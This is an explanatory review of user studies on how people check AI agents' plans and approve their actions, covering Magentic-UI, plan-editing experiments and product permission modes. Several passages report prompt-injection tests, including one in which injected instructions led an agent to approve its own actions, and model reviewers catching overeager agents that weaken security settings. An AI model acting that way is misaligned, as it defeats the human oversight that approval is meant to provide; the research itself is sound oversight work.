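# How people review and approve the plans and actions of AI agents: findings from user studies

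## How plan review and action approval work, and what a study can measure

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a code interpreter. A large language model chooses a step, receives the outcome and chooses the next one. An agent asked to buy the ingredients for a recipe fills a shopping cart and may charge a credit card, whereas a chatbot asked for the recipe only returns text. A run can last from a few minutes to a few hours, and some of the agent's actions are hard to undo.

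Agents make mistakes, and they sometimes do more than the task requires, which is known as overreach. They also read web pages and files written by strangers, which can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Most developers therefore give a person some chance to check the agent's work.

People can check an agent's work at three points. Before the run, the agent can show them a written plan. During the run, it can stop before a particular action and proceed only if the person allows it, which is called action approval. After the run, the person can inspect the result and the trace, which is the record of steps, explanations and screenshots that the agent shows. The approver is whoever accepts or rejects at any of these points, usually a person, though it can also be a second language model.

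### Magentic-UI, from plan to result

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research, offers all three checks. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, divides the work among specialised agents (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs code, and FileSurfer reads and converts files. The user is also a member of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign them steps such as solving a CAPTCHA.

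If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator starts by asking a question. Otherwise it writes a plan, which is an ordered list of steps. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For example, if the user wants a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer-using agents, the plan has two steps. WebSurfer searches for the papers and gathers their details, and Coder writes the titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links to a file.

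The user can accept this plan, edit it or have the Orchestrator regenerate it. To edit the plan, the user can reword, add, delete or reorder steps, either directly in the plan or by typing a message. The Orchestrator then updates the plan for the user to review again, and this repeats until the user explicitly accepts. This process is co-planning, in which the person and the agent agree on a written plan before execution starts. Magentic-UI is also an example of plan-then-execute, a design in which the agent writes the whole plan before carrying it out step by step. If the run goes off course, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and asks for approval again.

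Plan review can do more than catch errors. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to look on Amazon is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that line in a few seconds. An outside checker could not have marked the original plan as a mistake, which complicates scoring plan review by the number of errors people find.

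The plans are also short. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had two steps, and the longest plan across the three had nine. One step can cover many clicks and page loads, and the agents often did more within a step than its description implied. A user who accepts the step "find the papers" has therefore not seen or approved the individual actions that follow.

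Those actions go through a second mechanism, the action guard, which works in two stages:

- The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user. Scrolling a page never is, so it simply happens. Clicking a button falls under "maybe", since a button can open a menu or place an order.
- For the "maybe" cases a language-model judge reads the proposed action and the history of the task, and answers yes or no to whether a human must approve. Its instructions tell it to say yes if the action could affect someone's safety or security, would be hard to undo, touches privacy or important data, or has an impact on other people. Submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase are on the list of examples that need approval. Typing a harmless search query is not. When unsure, the judge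 should ask.

The user can then either allow or refuse the action. The judge's instructions are ambiguous about creating files. They list code that creates files the user has not approved among the examples that need a human, but code "creating or opening files" among those that do not. The approver is asked only about actions that the labels and the judge pass on, so if the judge wrongly lets an action through, a log of the approver's answers will not show the mistake.

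Mozannar and colleagues tested the safeguards on 24 adversarial scenarios, including phishing pop-ups and web pages with planted instructions, and none of the attacks worked in the default configuration. In most cases the agent stopped and waited for approval, or ignored the attack. But the scenarios tested whether the system would ask for approval, and a person can still approve a harmful action. In one scenario, the agent asked permission to read a private security key and, after getting approval, tried to do so. It failed only because it was running in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that did not contain the file. With the safeguards switched off, the researchers' prompt injections got the agent to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions.

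At the end, the user receives an answer and any files the agent made. To check them, the user can open each step of the trace, look at screenshots or ask follow-up questions. All of this depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out that being able to take over the browser at any time doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed that the agent picked museum tickets for the wrong day.

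### How products asked for permission in late 2026

Commercial agents combine plan review and action approval in different ways, and some now leave people fewer individual actions to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the clearest example. In March 2026 it required approval for every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In Anthropic's late-2026 documentation, interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the person. When that model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and the person gets a notification. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts asking the person for approval again. Users can still choose Manual mode, in which the agent asks before most edits, commands and network access. They can also choose plan mode, in which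 the agent researches and writes a plan that the person can edit in a text editor, approve or send back.

The code editor VS Code has stayed closer to the older arrangement. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists Manual as the default level, at which the person confirms anything the settings do not already allow. The optional Assisted level resembles Magentic-UI's guard. A model judges each tool call, and the person decides on any it does not approve. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a sandbox to determine when approval is needed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the agent works freely inside the project folder but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Those requests go to the user unless a setting sends them to a reviewer agent.

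Browser agents tend to request access to websites separately from approval for consequential steps. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks permission before visiting each new website by default, and asks for separate confirmation before actions such as booking or paying. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task". Gemini should later ask before it sends messages or submits forms, and it may leave the final step of a purchase to the user. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, only the older of two side panels has plan approval. The newer one has no plan to approve and defaults to automatic approval.

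A study in which people answer every request therefore closely matches how some of these products work by default, but matches others only in a mode that the user has to switch on. When a model screens requests first, the person sees fewer requests and a different mix of them.

### Catch rate and approval rate

Two measures are common in this field and easy to confuse. The catch rate is the share of faulty plans, actions or results that the approver rejects or corrects. The approval rate is the share of all requests, faulty or not, that the approver allows.

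Take an invented example. An agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and the approver allows 950. The approval rate is 95%. The catch rate depends entirely on which 50 requests the approver refused:

| Harmful requests among the 50 refusals | Approval rate | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 100% | 30 of 980 |
| 1 (about what chance would give) | 95% | 5% | 49 of 980 |
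| 0 | 95% | 0% | 50 of 980 |

The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When *p* is 2%, an approver who catches every harmful request has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none, if both treat harmless requests the same way. Refusing slightly more harmless requests can lower the rate by as much. So a high approval rate does not by itself show that someone is rubber-stamping, since most of what an agent asks for may be fine. An extremely high rate does limit how many harmful requests the approver could have caught. An approver who allowed 990 of the 1,000 requests refused only ten, and so caught at most half of the 20 harmful ones.

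Real figures show the same gap, though the approver in this case is a model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the reviewer agent that can approve or deny actions in place of the user in Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox in OpenAI's internal traffic. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent was overeager, for example by weakening security settings without being asked. The two rates come from different sets of requests because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on.

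The approval rate also depends on which actions are counted. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, 720 of them went to the reviewer, and the reviewer denied seven. The approval rate is about 99% if only the reviewed actions are counted, and 99.93% if all the agent's actions are.

A study that measures how many faulty requests approvers catch also needs to measure how often they refuse sound ones, because an approver who refuses everything catches every fault but makes the agent useless. Someone also has to know in advance which requests are faulty. The kinds of study that researchers have run differ most in how they handle this requirement.

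### What each kind of study can show

Much of this work stems from a worry older than language models, that people watch a machine less closely once it has proved dependable. Psychologists found this effect in studies of pilots and plant operators and called it complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers worked at a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. The effect disappeared when watching the engines was their only job. People who use agents usually have other things to do, and freeing time for those is a large part of why they use agents.

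Observed sessions are the smallest studies. Researchers watch about a dozen people use an agent, ask them to think aloud and interview them afterwards, as Mozannar and colleagues did with 12 users for an hour each. These sessions are good for finding out what people look at, which prompts annoy them and why they let something pass. A dozen people are too few to reliably measure how often users catch an agent's mistakes, particularly if each person directs the agent differently. An hour is also too short to show how people review an agent's work after months of use.

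In experiments with planted errors, researchers know in advance which actions are wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules beforehand. Every participant faced the same seven cases of overreach, so the groups' catch rates can be compared directly. Yan also recorded whether the actions that the tasks required went through, so that blocking every action would not count as success.

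This method makes the experiment less realistic. No real money or email was at stake, and 39% of the actions were overreach, far more than the 2% in the invented example above. People who see a bad request every few minutes may stay more alert than people who see one a month, so a catch rate from such an experiment may not carry over to daily use. Experiments on plan editing and on finished work use the same method. In the later studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for instance, participants were given a task the agent had already completed and had to judge whether its answer was right.

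Usage logs, by contrast, cover real work over long periods, so they are well suited to studying habituation, the weakening response to a prompt that someone has seen many times. They can also reveal behaviour that a laboratory would never provoke. Trębacz and colleagues found in OpenAI's internal traffic that a sizable minority of users had set a rule allowing every command that begins with the word "python", which defeats most of the purpose of asking for approval. But logs rarely record whether an approved action was a mistake, so researchers can easily calculate approval rates but can seldom calculate the share of mistakes that people catch. A rise in approvals over time can mean that people have stopped reading, that the agent has improved, or that people now give it easier work.

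Many evaluations replace people with simulated users, which are language models instructed to answer, advise or approve in a person's place. Simulated users cost little and can repeat a task hundreds of times. Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI this way. Such tests can show whether an agent uses good advice when it gets it, but only data from people can show how often a tired or distracted person would give that advice.

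## What people did in observed sessions with Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI's developers watched 12 people use it for an hour each, and two papers describe the sessions. In July 2025, Mozannar and colleagues reported participants' opinions of the interface and a usability score, but did not count errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported error counts in February 2026, in the first of three studies on how people check an agent's work.

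The two papers cover the same sessions, so their evidence comes from 12 people, not 24. In both, the participants had never used Magentic-UI and carried out the same three tasks, apart from a small change in the wording of the pizza task. Many quotations appear in both papers under the same participant number, such as P9's "I'm just gonna trust it." All six people who wrote the second paper also worked on the first, and they mention that the study informed several research projects. Because the participant numbers match, readers can compare what a person said about the interface in one paper with what went wrong for that person in the other.

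### The three tasks and their results

All 12 worked for a large technology firm. In the previous 30 days, ten of them had used a research agent and six had used an agent that operates a computer. They watched a demonstration, ran a practice search for publications and then started three tasks at once:

- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown to a cart.
- Find all the appetizers with tuna on the recipe site Just One Cookbook, and save their names and links in an alphabetical spreadsheet file.
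- Work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they went four times in a year.

The researchers chose tasks that needed checking and were likely to make the agent ask for help or approval. Participants thought aloud as they worked. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again. Those with time left ran a task of their own, and the sessions ended with a questionnaire and an interview.

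Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked the results by hand:

| Result | Pizza | Recipes | Aquarium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptable | – | 4 | – |
| Wrong | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| **All completed attempts** | **9** | **10** | **12** |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Technical failure | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The table counts attempts, so a participant who changed the plan after the first answer and ran it again appears twice. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result even though a person was there to check. Participants could have noticed mistakes in some of these, because an attempt counts as wrong even if the participant saw the mistake but could not fix it. A correct attempt may have contained no mistake to catch. The study had no comparison group in which the agent worked alone, so the figures don't measure how much the participants helped.

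Only one pizza order was wrong, that of P5, who had added garlic puffs and fries. P5 read the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. This is a silent defect, an error that no warning or failed test reveals.

The recipe task asked for all the appetizers on a site, and only one of the ten lists was fully correct. In most of the five wrong attempts, the agent did not scroll to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the other four lists as acceptable. Three of these were reasonable but incomplete, and the agent had compiled them in a way the researchers had not expected. In the fourth case, P1 saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and called that "probably good enough".

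### The aquarium question

The aquarium task looks like simple arithmetic:

saving = 4 × (2*a* + *y*) − *m*

Here *a* is the price of an adult ticket, *y* the price of a youth ticket and *m* the price of an annual family pass. According to Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Your Visit*, the five-year-old needs a youth ticket and the two-year-old gets in free.

In November 2026, Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page listed the pass at $249 a year for up to two adults and six children. Ticket prices are harder to determine because the task did not specify any dates. The aquarium sets a separate price for each date, depending on how busy it expects to be, and may raise that price as the date approaches.

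In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Because the family goes four times, a $5 error in the estimate changes the saving by $20, and the final figure looks just as definite as one based on real prices. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would notice is wide, from about 12% to 88%.

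Even fewer participants, only two, noticed that the agent had assumed the user was not a Washington resident. Residents have to tick a box to see their prices. Magentic-UI had prompted one of the two participants, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but Magentic-UI did not fulfil both requests. In a similar task about the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user did live in Washington. The family was the same in both tasks, so the layout of the websites probably caused the difference.

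Three participants noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day. One wanted to use the average, another the highest price and the third only weekend prices. When P3 told the agent to use a weekend day, it chose Monday's prices. Ten answers were wrong even though Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

### What people changed in the plans

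Reviewing the plan would not have exposed most of these problems. "Find the ticket prices" is a sensible step, and the missing youth price becomes apparent only once the agent is on the website. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write more generally that the agent makes many of its assumptions at moments nobody can predict during co-planning.

Seven of the 12 participants edited plans to add their own preferences, the most common reason for editing. Four said it was easy to put what they wanted into a plan, and P6 found it easier than creating a plan from scratch. P6 also called co-planning their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective. P1 said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because they were a first-time user and did not yet have a clear idea of how the system worked. Five participants found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. These numbers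 come from remarks during the sessions and interviews, so a participant who did not mention a problem may still have had it.

Ten participants changed part of the plan after the agent had started, with mixed success. Four thought the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not taken their changes into account. P5, who had added an option, felt that the agent stuck too closely to its existing plan. Three people wanted the agent to show more clearly what had changed when it revised a plan.

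Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes a successor to Magentic-UI, released in 2026. The new system plans incrementally, which its developers say makes it easier to correct course during a long task.

### Which approvals people wanted

Participants wanted to approve actions they considered risky. Four named payments, one named sending emails and one named subscribing to something. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart. Three also found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting a change. This approval has some use because the agent did not always make the change, but the user has to find the change in the new plan before they can check it.

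Two participants thought the number of approval prompts was about right, and two preferred more than strictly necessary so that nothing important would happen without their involvement.

P5, one of the six participants who thought the cart approvals were unnecessary, had a pizza order go wrong because an item never reached the cart. More careful approval would probably not have prevented this, because the prompt comes before the action. P5 could have caught the error only by checking the cart afterwards.

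Four participants wanted to be able to suggest an alternative to an action, as well as allow or refuse it. For example, someone asked to approve an order for a large pizza might want a medium one. Without a third option, they must either refuse an order that is mostly correct or accept the wrong size. Someone counting refusals later couldn't tell whether the person thought the action was dangerous or only wanted to change the size.

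People were more open to questions about what they wanted. Five participants wished the agent would ask more of these questions when a task was vague. P3, who was looking for restaurants, wanted it to ask about budget and diet. P2 and P6 preferred to get several questions in one interruption.

Microsoft later took a similar approach in *Fara-1.5* (2026), training the browser model to stop when information is missing, when the task is ambiguous, and before irreversible actions that the user has not authorised. Microsoft Research also adjusted when the model stops so that its safety checks would no longer block useful tasks such as filling in forms.

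### How people checked the work

Some participants checked far more than others. P8 went through the code and all the screenshots, whereas P10 glanced at the results as they appeared. Four participants concentrated on the final result rather than the trace. Four, including P8, said or showed that they looked into the details only when something in the output seemed wrong. Checking this way works for an absurd answer but can miss a plausible one, such as an estimated ticket price.

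Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but did not look into them. P9 noticed the agent getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway. P9 also felt confident leaving several tasks running in the background because the system seemed to have a lot of safeguards. Those safeguards are meant to stop risky actions, not to check whether a price is right.

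Most people did not want to watch the agent constantly. Eight of the 12 complained that it was slow, and many wanted to leave it running while they did something else. P12 said that having to keep watching "defeats the whole purpose". But a person who comes back later has to work out what happened. Four participants found this easy, partly because of the summaries, while P5 and P8 found it difficult. Nine complained that the reasoning text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful.

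In the preliminary part of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 users of AI agents similarly accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly, and recognised the lapse only afterwards.

Five participants revised their goal after seeing some or all of the result, for example by adding dishes once they had seen the menu. Three asked for a different format. When the restaurant's website had technical problems, P8 asked for a table comparing several vendors. P1, P4 and P7 saw no need to correct minor inaccuracies.

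Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring when a participant changed the task. With a fixed answer key, they would have marked some results as wrong even though the participant had got what they asked for. A participant who leaves an error in place may also have seen it and decided that it does not matter.

### Ease of use and wanting to use it

Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which usability researchers usually treat 68 as average. Nine of the 12 participants agreed that the system was easy to use, and 11 did not find it unnecessarily complex, but only five said they would like to use it frequently.

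Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people may have little need for help with web tasks, or that this kind of interface may not suit frequent use. Participants' views varied widely. P12 did not want to use such agents at all because of the loss of control, while P7 could imagine using Magentic-UI as often as ChatGPT.

These participants rated the interface as easy to use after an hour in which about half of the completed attempts had gone wrong, so a good usability score is weak evidence of how well people supervise an agent.

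### What 12 people and a 2025 agent can show

The sessions show that people who already use agents can miss an estimated price, believe an inaccurate log and ignore their own doubts. The small number of participants and the set-up make it hard to say how common these mistakes are. They were probably more frequent than in ordinary use, because the researchers picked tasks that sometimes caused errors and had participants supervise three at once in an interface they were still learning. But thinking aloud during the study may have made participants more careful than they would be alone, and employees of a technology firm may be better than most people at reading code or making sense of a log.

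Participants also deliberately tried requests they were not sure the agent could handle, expecting to learn from the results where to focus their checking. With more practice, they might have become better at spotting the agent's typical mistakes, or they might have stopped checking for them.

Some of these difficulties also occur with other agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The tasks were simple and people generally completed them, but they often misjudged what the agents could do, and the agents produced an overwhelming amount of material.

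The error counts come from an agent built in 2025. When Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI that spring without a user, using OpenAI's o4-mini model, it correctly answered only 27.6% of the questions in AssistantBench, the set of web research questions that inspired the three tasks. Ten wrong answers out of 12 on the aquarium question are therefore unsurprising. By 2026, the largest browser model in the Fara1.5 family had scored over 90% on Online-Mind2Web, a different set of web tasks.

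Newer agents still make mistakes that someone has to find. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A better agent would probably scroll down to the appetizers and find the youth price. It would still have to ask or guess which days the family planned to visit, and the three participants who thought about this each gave a different answer.

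## Experiments on editing the plan before the agent acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people's edits improve an agent's results. The experiment had 248 participants and six everyday tasks. Unlike the Magentic-UI sessions, it also included a group in which the agent worked alone. Letting people edit the plan improved some runs and made others worse, with no clear difference on average.

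### What participants could change

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model in 2025. It wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels (2, 2.1, 2.1.1), then turned each top-level step into a single action, such as a call to a banking tool. The tools were simulated.

The researchers varied whether people took part in planning, in execution, in both or in neither:

- 63 people took part in neither stage. They saw the agent's plan and its results, and said whether they trusted them.
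- 64 people took part in execution only.
- 61 people edited the plan only.
- 60 people did both.

In the planning stage, participants could reword, add, delete or split steps. A button showed them every action the agent could perform. In the execution stage, the agent proposed one action at a time. Participants could approve it, send written feedback so that the agent tried again, or pick a different action from a list and fill in the details. They could also ask for another attempt after seeing the result. They could not go back to the plan or insert an extra action.

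Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 involved in execution changed at least one action. Participants earned a five-pence bonus for each top-rated plan and each correct result.

A small pilot group had rated three of the tasks as riskier: a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a booking for a TV repair. The less risky tasks were setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Because all three riskier tasks began with a faulty plan and all three less risky ones with a correct plan, the experiment cannot show whether risk made people more careful.

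### How the researchers scored plans, results and trust

He et al. rated each plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole task with all the necessary details, 4 if some details were missing or wrong, and 3 if a step would lead to the wrong action. A plan scored 2 if it covered the task but broke the format rules, for example by packing two actions into one top-level step, and 1 if it did not cover the task.

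The researchers scored execution in two ways. The strict score required exactly the reference solution's sequence of actions. The more lenient score, execution accuracy, required a correct result and allowed harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search. In the TV repair task, when people were involved only in execution, 12% of runs matched the reference sequence and 42% reached a correct result.

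The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Trust in the execution counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

### A missing currency trade

In the currency task, the user asks the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two top-level steps. Step 1 logs in to the account, and step 2, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", contains the euro purchase (2.1) and the dollar sale (2.2).

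The plan includes everything the user asked for. But each top-level step produces only one action, so the agent logs in, buys the euros and never sells the dollars.

The user can fix the plan by pressing "Split step" at 2.2, which moves the dollar sale into a new step 3, and typing a heading for that step. The agent can then make both trades. Few people did this successfully. The agent never completed the task from its original plan, while about 14 of 121 people got a correct result (10% of those who only edited plans and 13% of those involved at both stages).

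Nobody in the execution-only group succeeded. They could correct any action the agent proposed but could not add the one it had left out.

### Where editing helped and where it did harm

The table shows the average plan score and the share of correct results. Edited plans have two scores, one for the group involved only in planning and one for the group involved at both stages.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct: neither stage | Correct: execution only | Correct: planning only | Correct: both stages |
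|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| **Average** | **3.8** | **3.6 / 3.7** | **54%** | **53%** | **47%** | **56%** |

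Involvement in planning significantly improved results on the currency task and significantly worsened them on the alarm task. It had no statistically significant effect on results in the other four tasks.

The alarm task shows how editing can make a good plan worse. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 a.m. every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 p.m. The agent planned to set the weekday alarm, cancel Thursday's and create the evening one. This plan worked in 95% of runs without user involvement, but accuracy fell to 75% among people who only edited plans.

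According to the paper's counts of button presses, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. We can't tell from these counts which edits made the plans worse. Only the TV repair plan contained a step that needed deleting, a final "Notify the user" that matched none of the agent's tools, and even that plan's average score fell after editing. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have cut details that the agent needed.

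Across the experiment, 744 plans started with a score of 5 (three for each participant), and 717 plans had that score when execution began. The 717 include any faulty plans that users had raised to a 5, so users must have made at least 27 of the original 744 worse. The true number may be slightly higher, because the researchers excluded four participants who had produced mostly low-quality plans.

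Whether editing pays off depends on how often the agent's plan is wrong to begin with. Let *q* be the share of plans that are faulty, *r* the chance that a user repairs a faulty plan and *d* the chance that a user spoils a sound one. Editing increases the number of sound plans only if

*qr* > (1 − *q*)*d*.

Half the plans in this experiment were faulty, so edits would improve correctness on average if users repaired a larger share of the faulty plans than they spoiled of the sound ones. If one plan in ten is faulty, the share repaired has to be more than nine times the share spoiled. As agents get better at planning, it becomes harder for edits to improve correctness on average, although people can still use them to add preferences.

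Being involved in execution helped people most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Even among people who could approve or change its actions, only about 22% got the right trip, compared with about 5% of those who could not.

Taking part also increased people's workload, which He and colleagues measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. People involved in planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those involved in execution reported more effort. The researchers paid the group involved at both stages for ten minutes beyond the expected half hour.

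People were also less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in. This is not necessarily a drawback, because the group that took part in neither stage was the most confident, even though 46% of its results were wrong.

### Do plausible plans mislead people?

People who worked on a plan did not judge it any better, although the researchers had expected them to. Calibrated trust in the plan averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups, which is what people would score by trusting every plan when half the plans are good. He and colleagues suggest that people misjudged the plans because even the faulty ones looked plausible, being well organised and covering most of the task.

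The answers of the group with no involvement support part of this explanation. Everyone in that group judged the same six plans, so the calibration scores also reveal how many people trusted each one:

| Task | Plan score | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
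| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the faulty plans and 87% trusted the correct ones. Over the whole experiment, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056. Calibrated trust correlated strongly with plan quality, at 0.723, but this does not mean that people judge better when plans are good. If everyone trusted every plan, the correlation would be close to 1, because trust in a good plan counts as calibrated and trust in a faulty one as miscalibrated.

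So people hardly distinguished between good and bad plans. It is less clear that this was because the bad plans looked plausible, since every plan had the same tidy format. Testing this explanation would require some faulty plans that looked bad.

The scoring also explains part of the poor calibration. Participants judged whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers compared their answers with the plan's score. The credit card plan scored 3 because it lacked a step to look up the full card number, so people who trusted it counted as miscalibrated even though it led to a correct result 78% of the time. Trusting the Japan plan counted as good calibration, although that plan almost always led to a wrong result.

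Participants may also have lacked the knowledge to find the faults. To see what was wrong with the currency plan, they had to remember from the tutorial that each top-level step produces one action. Someone who only compared the plan with the request would have found both trades in it. The small bonus and the simulated bank account gave people little reason to look further. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

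Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a similar limit when people worked without AI. They asked 20 professionals to improve a flawed plan for a data analysis and to criticise a flawed notebook of results. More than half the participants raised most of the mistakes stated in the text, but almost nobody raised those that required checking a claim against the evidence. For example, the notebook reported correlations very close to zero and then explained what a negative correlation would mean, and none of the 20 noticed the mismatch. The currency plan required a similar check against the rules for carrying it out.

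*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompting people to think keeps them from accepting AI plans too readily. The study had 214 participants and five writing tasks. Three of the AI's plans contained a believable mistake, such as a missing step, and the draft that came with each plan contained the same mistake. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to imagine that the most important step had changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed". Nobody edited the plan before the AI wrote the draft.

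People's feedback was less accurate when the plan was faulty. Those who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was significant only compared with those who imagined a changed step, not the control group.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the groups in the opposite order for accuracy. It also found that people were more accurate on the faulty plans. Both findings reverse those of the first analysis, which could happen if one analysis had counted right answers as wrong. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that prompts of this kind help.

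### Cocoa and other planning tools

Evaluations of other planning tools mostly test whether people prefer them to a different interface, and do not compare them with an agent working alone. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that helps researchers with their reading and planning inside a document. It proposes a plan, and the researcher can edit the steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. The researcher can also edit the plan during the run, for example by removing irrelevant papers from the result of one step, rerunning that step and then changing the ones that follow. Participants in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment could not do this, and one suggested alternating between planning and testing.

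Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and a chat interface with the same underlying agent to work on open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chat (median 4 versus 3 out of 5). Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants made 28 edits across the 86 steps they completed and added 12 steps. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session inspecting the agent's output without changing anything, compared with 54% with the chat.

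In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing arguments.

The questions were open-ended and had no answer key, so the researchers could not measure whether the edits made the results more accurate. Many edits expressed a preference, as in the Magentic-UI sessions. One participant reran a search to get papers from their preferred venues, and another deleted a step about autonomous vehicles because it was off topic.

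The chat interface had neither an editable plan nor step-by-step execution, so either feature could explain the better steering. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a version with an editable plan but no step-by-step execution would have been another useful comparison.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) similarly compares Pista, a spreadsheet agent whose steps users can review and edit one by one, with a baseline agent. With the baseline, participants had to write a new prompt and go through all the changes again. With Pista, they felt more in control and could make a single edit instead of prompting repeatedly. The main benefit was easier steering, and the quality of the spreadsheets did not suffer.

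*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of AMBIPOM, a plan editor that displays a plan as a graph. Thirteen people at an industry research lab used it to repair plans that could contain errors. In the basic version, they could edit the graph by hand or ask a model to rewrite the whole plan. The advanced version could also rewrite a selected part, or merge and split steps automatically. The researchers expected the advanced version to produce better plans, but people made slightly better ones with the basic version. With 13 participants, this difference may be due to chance.

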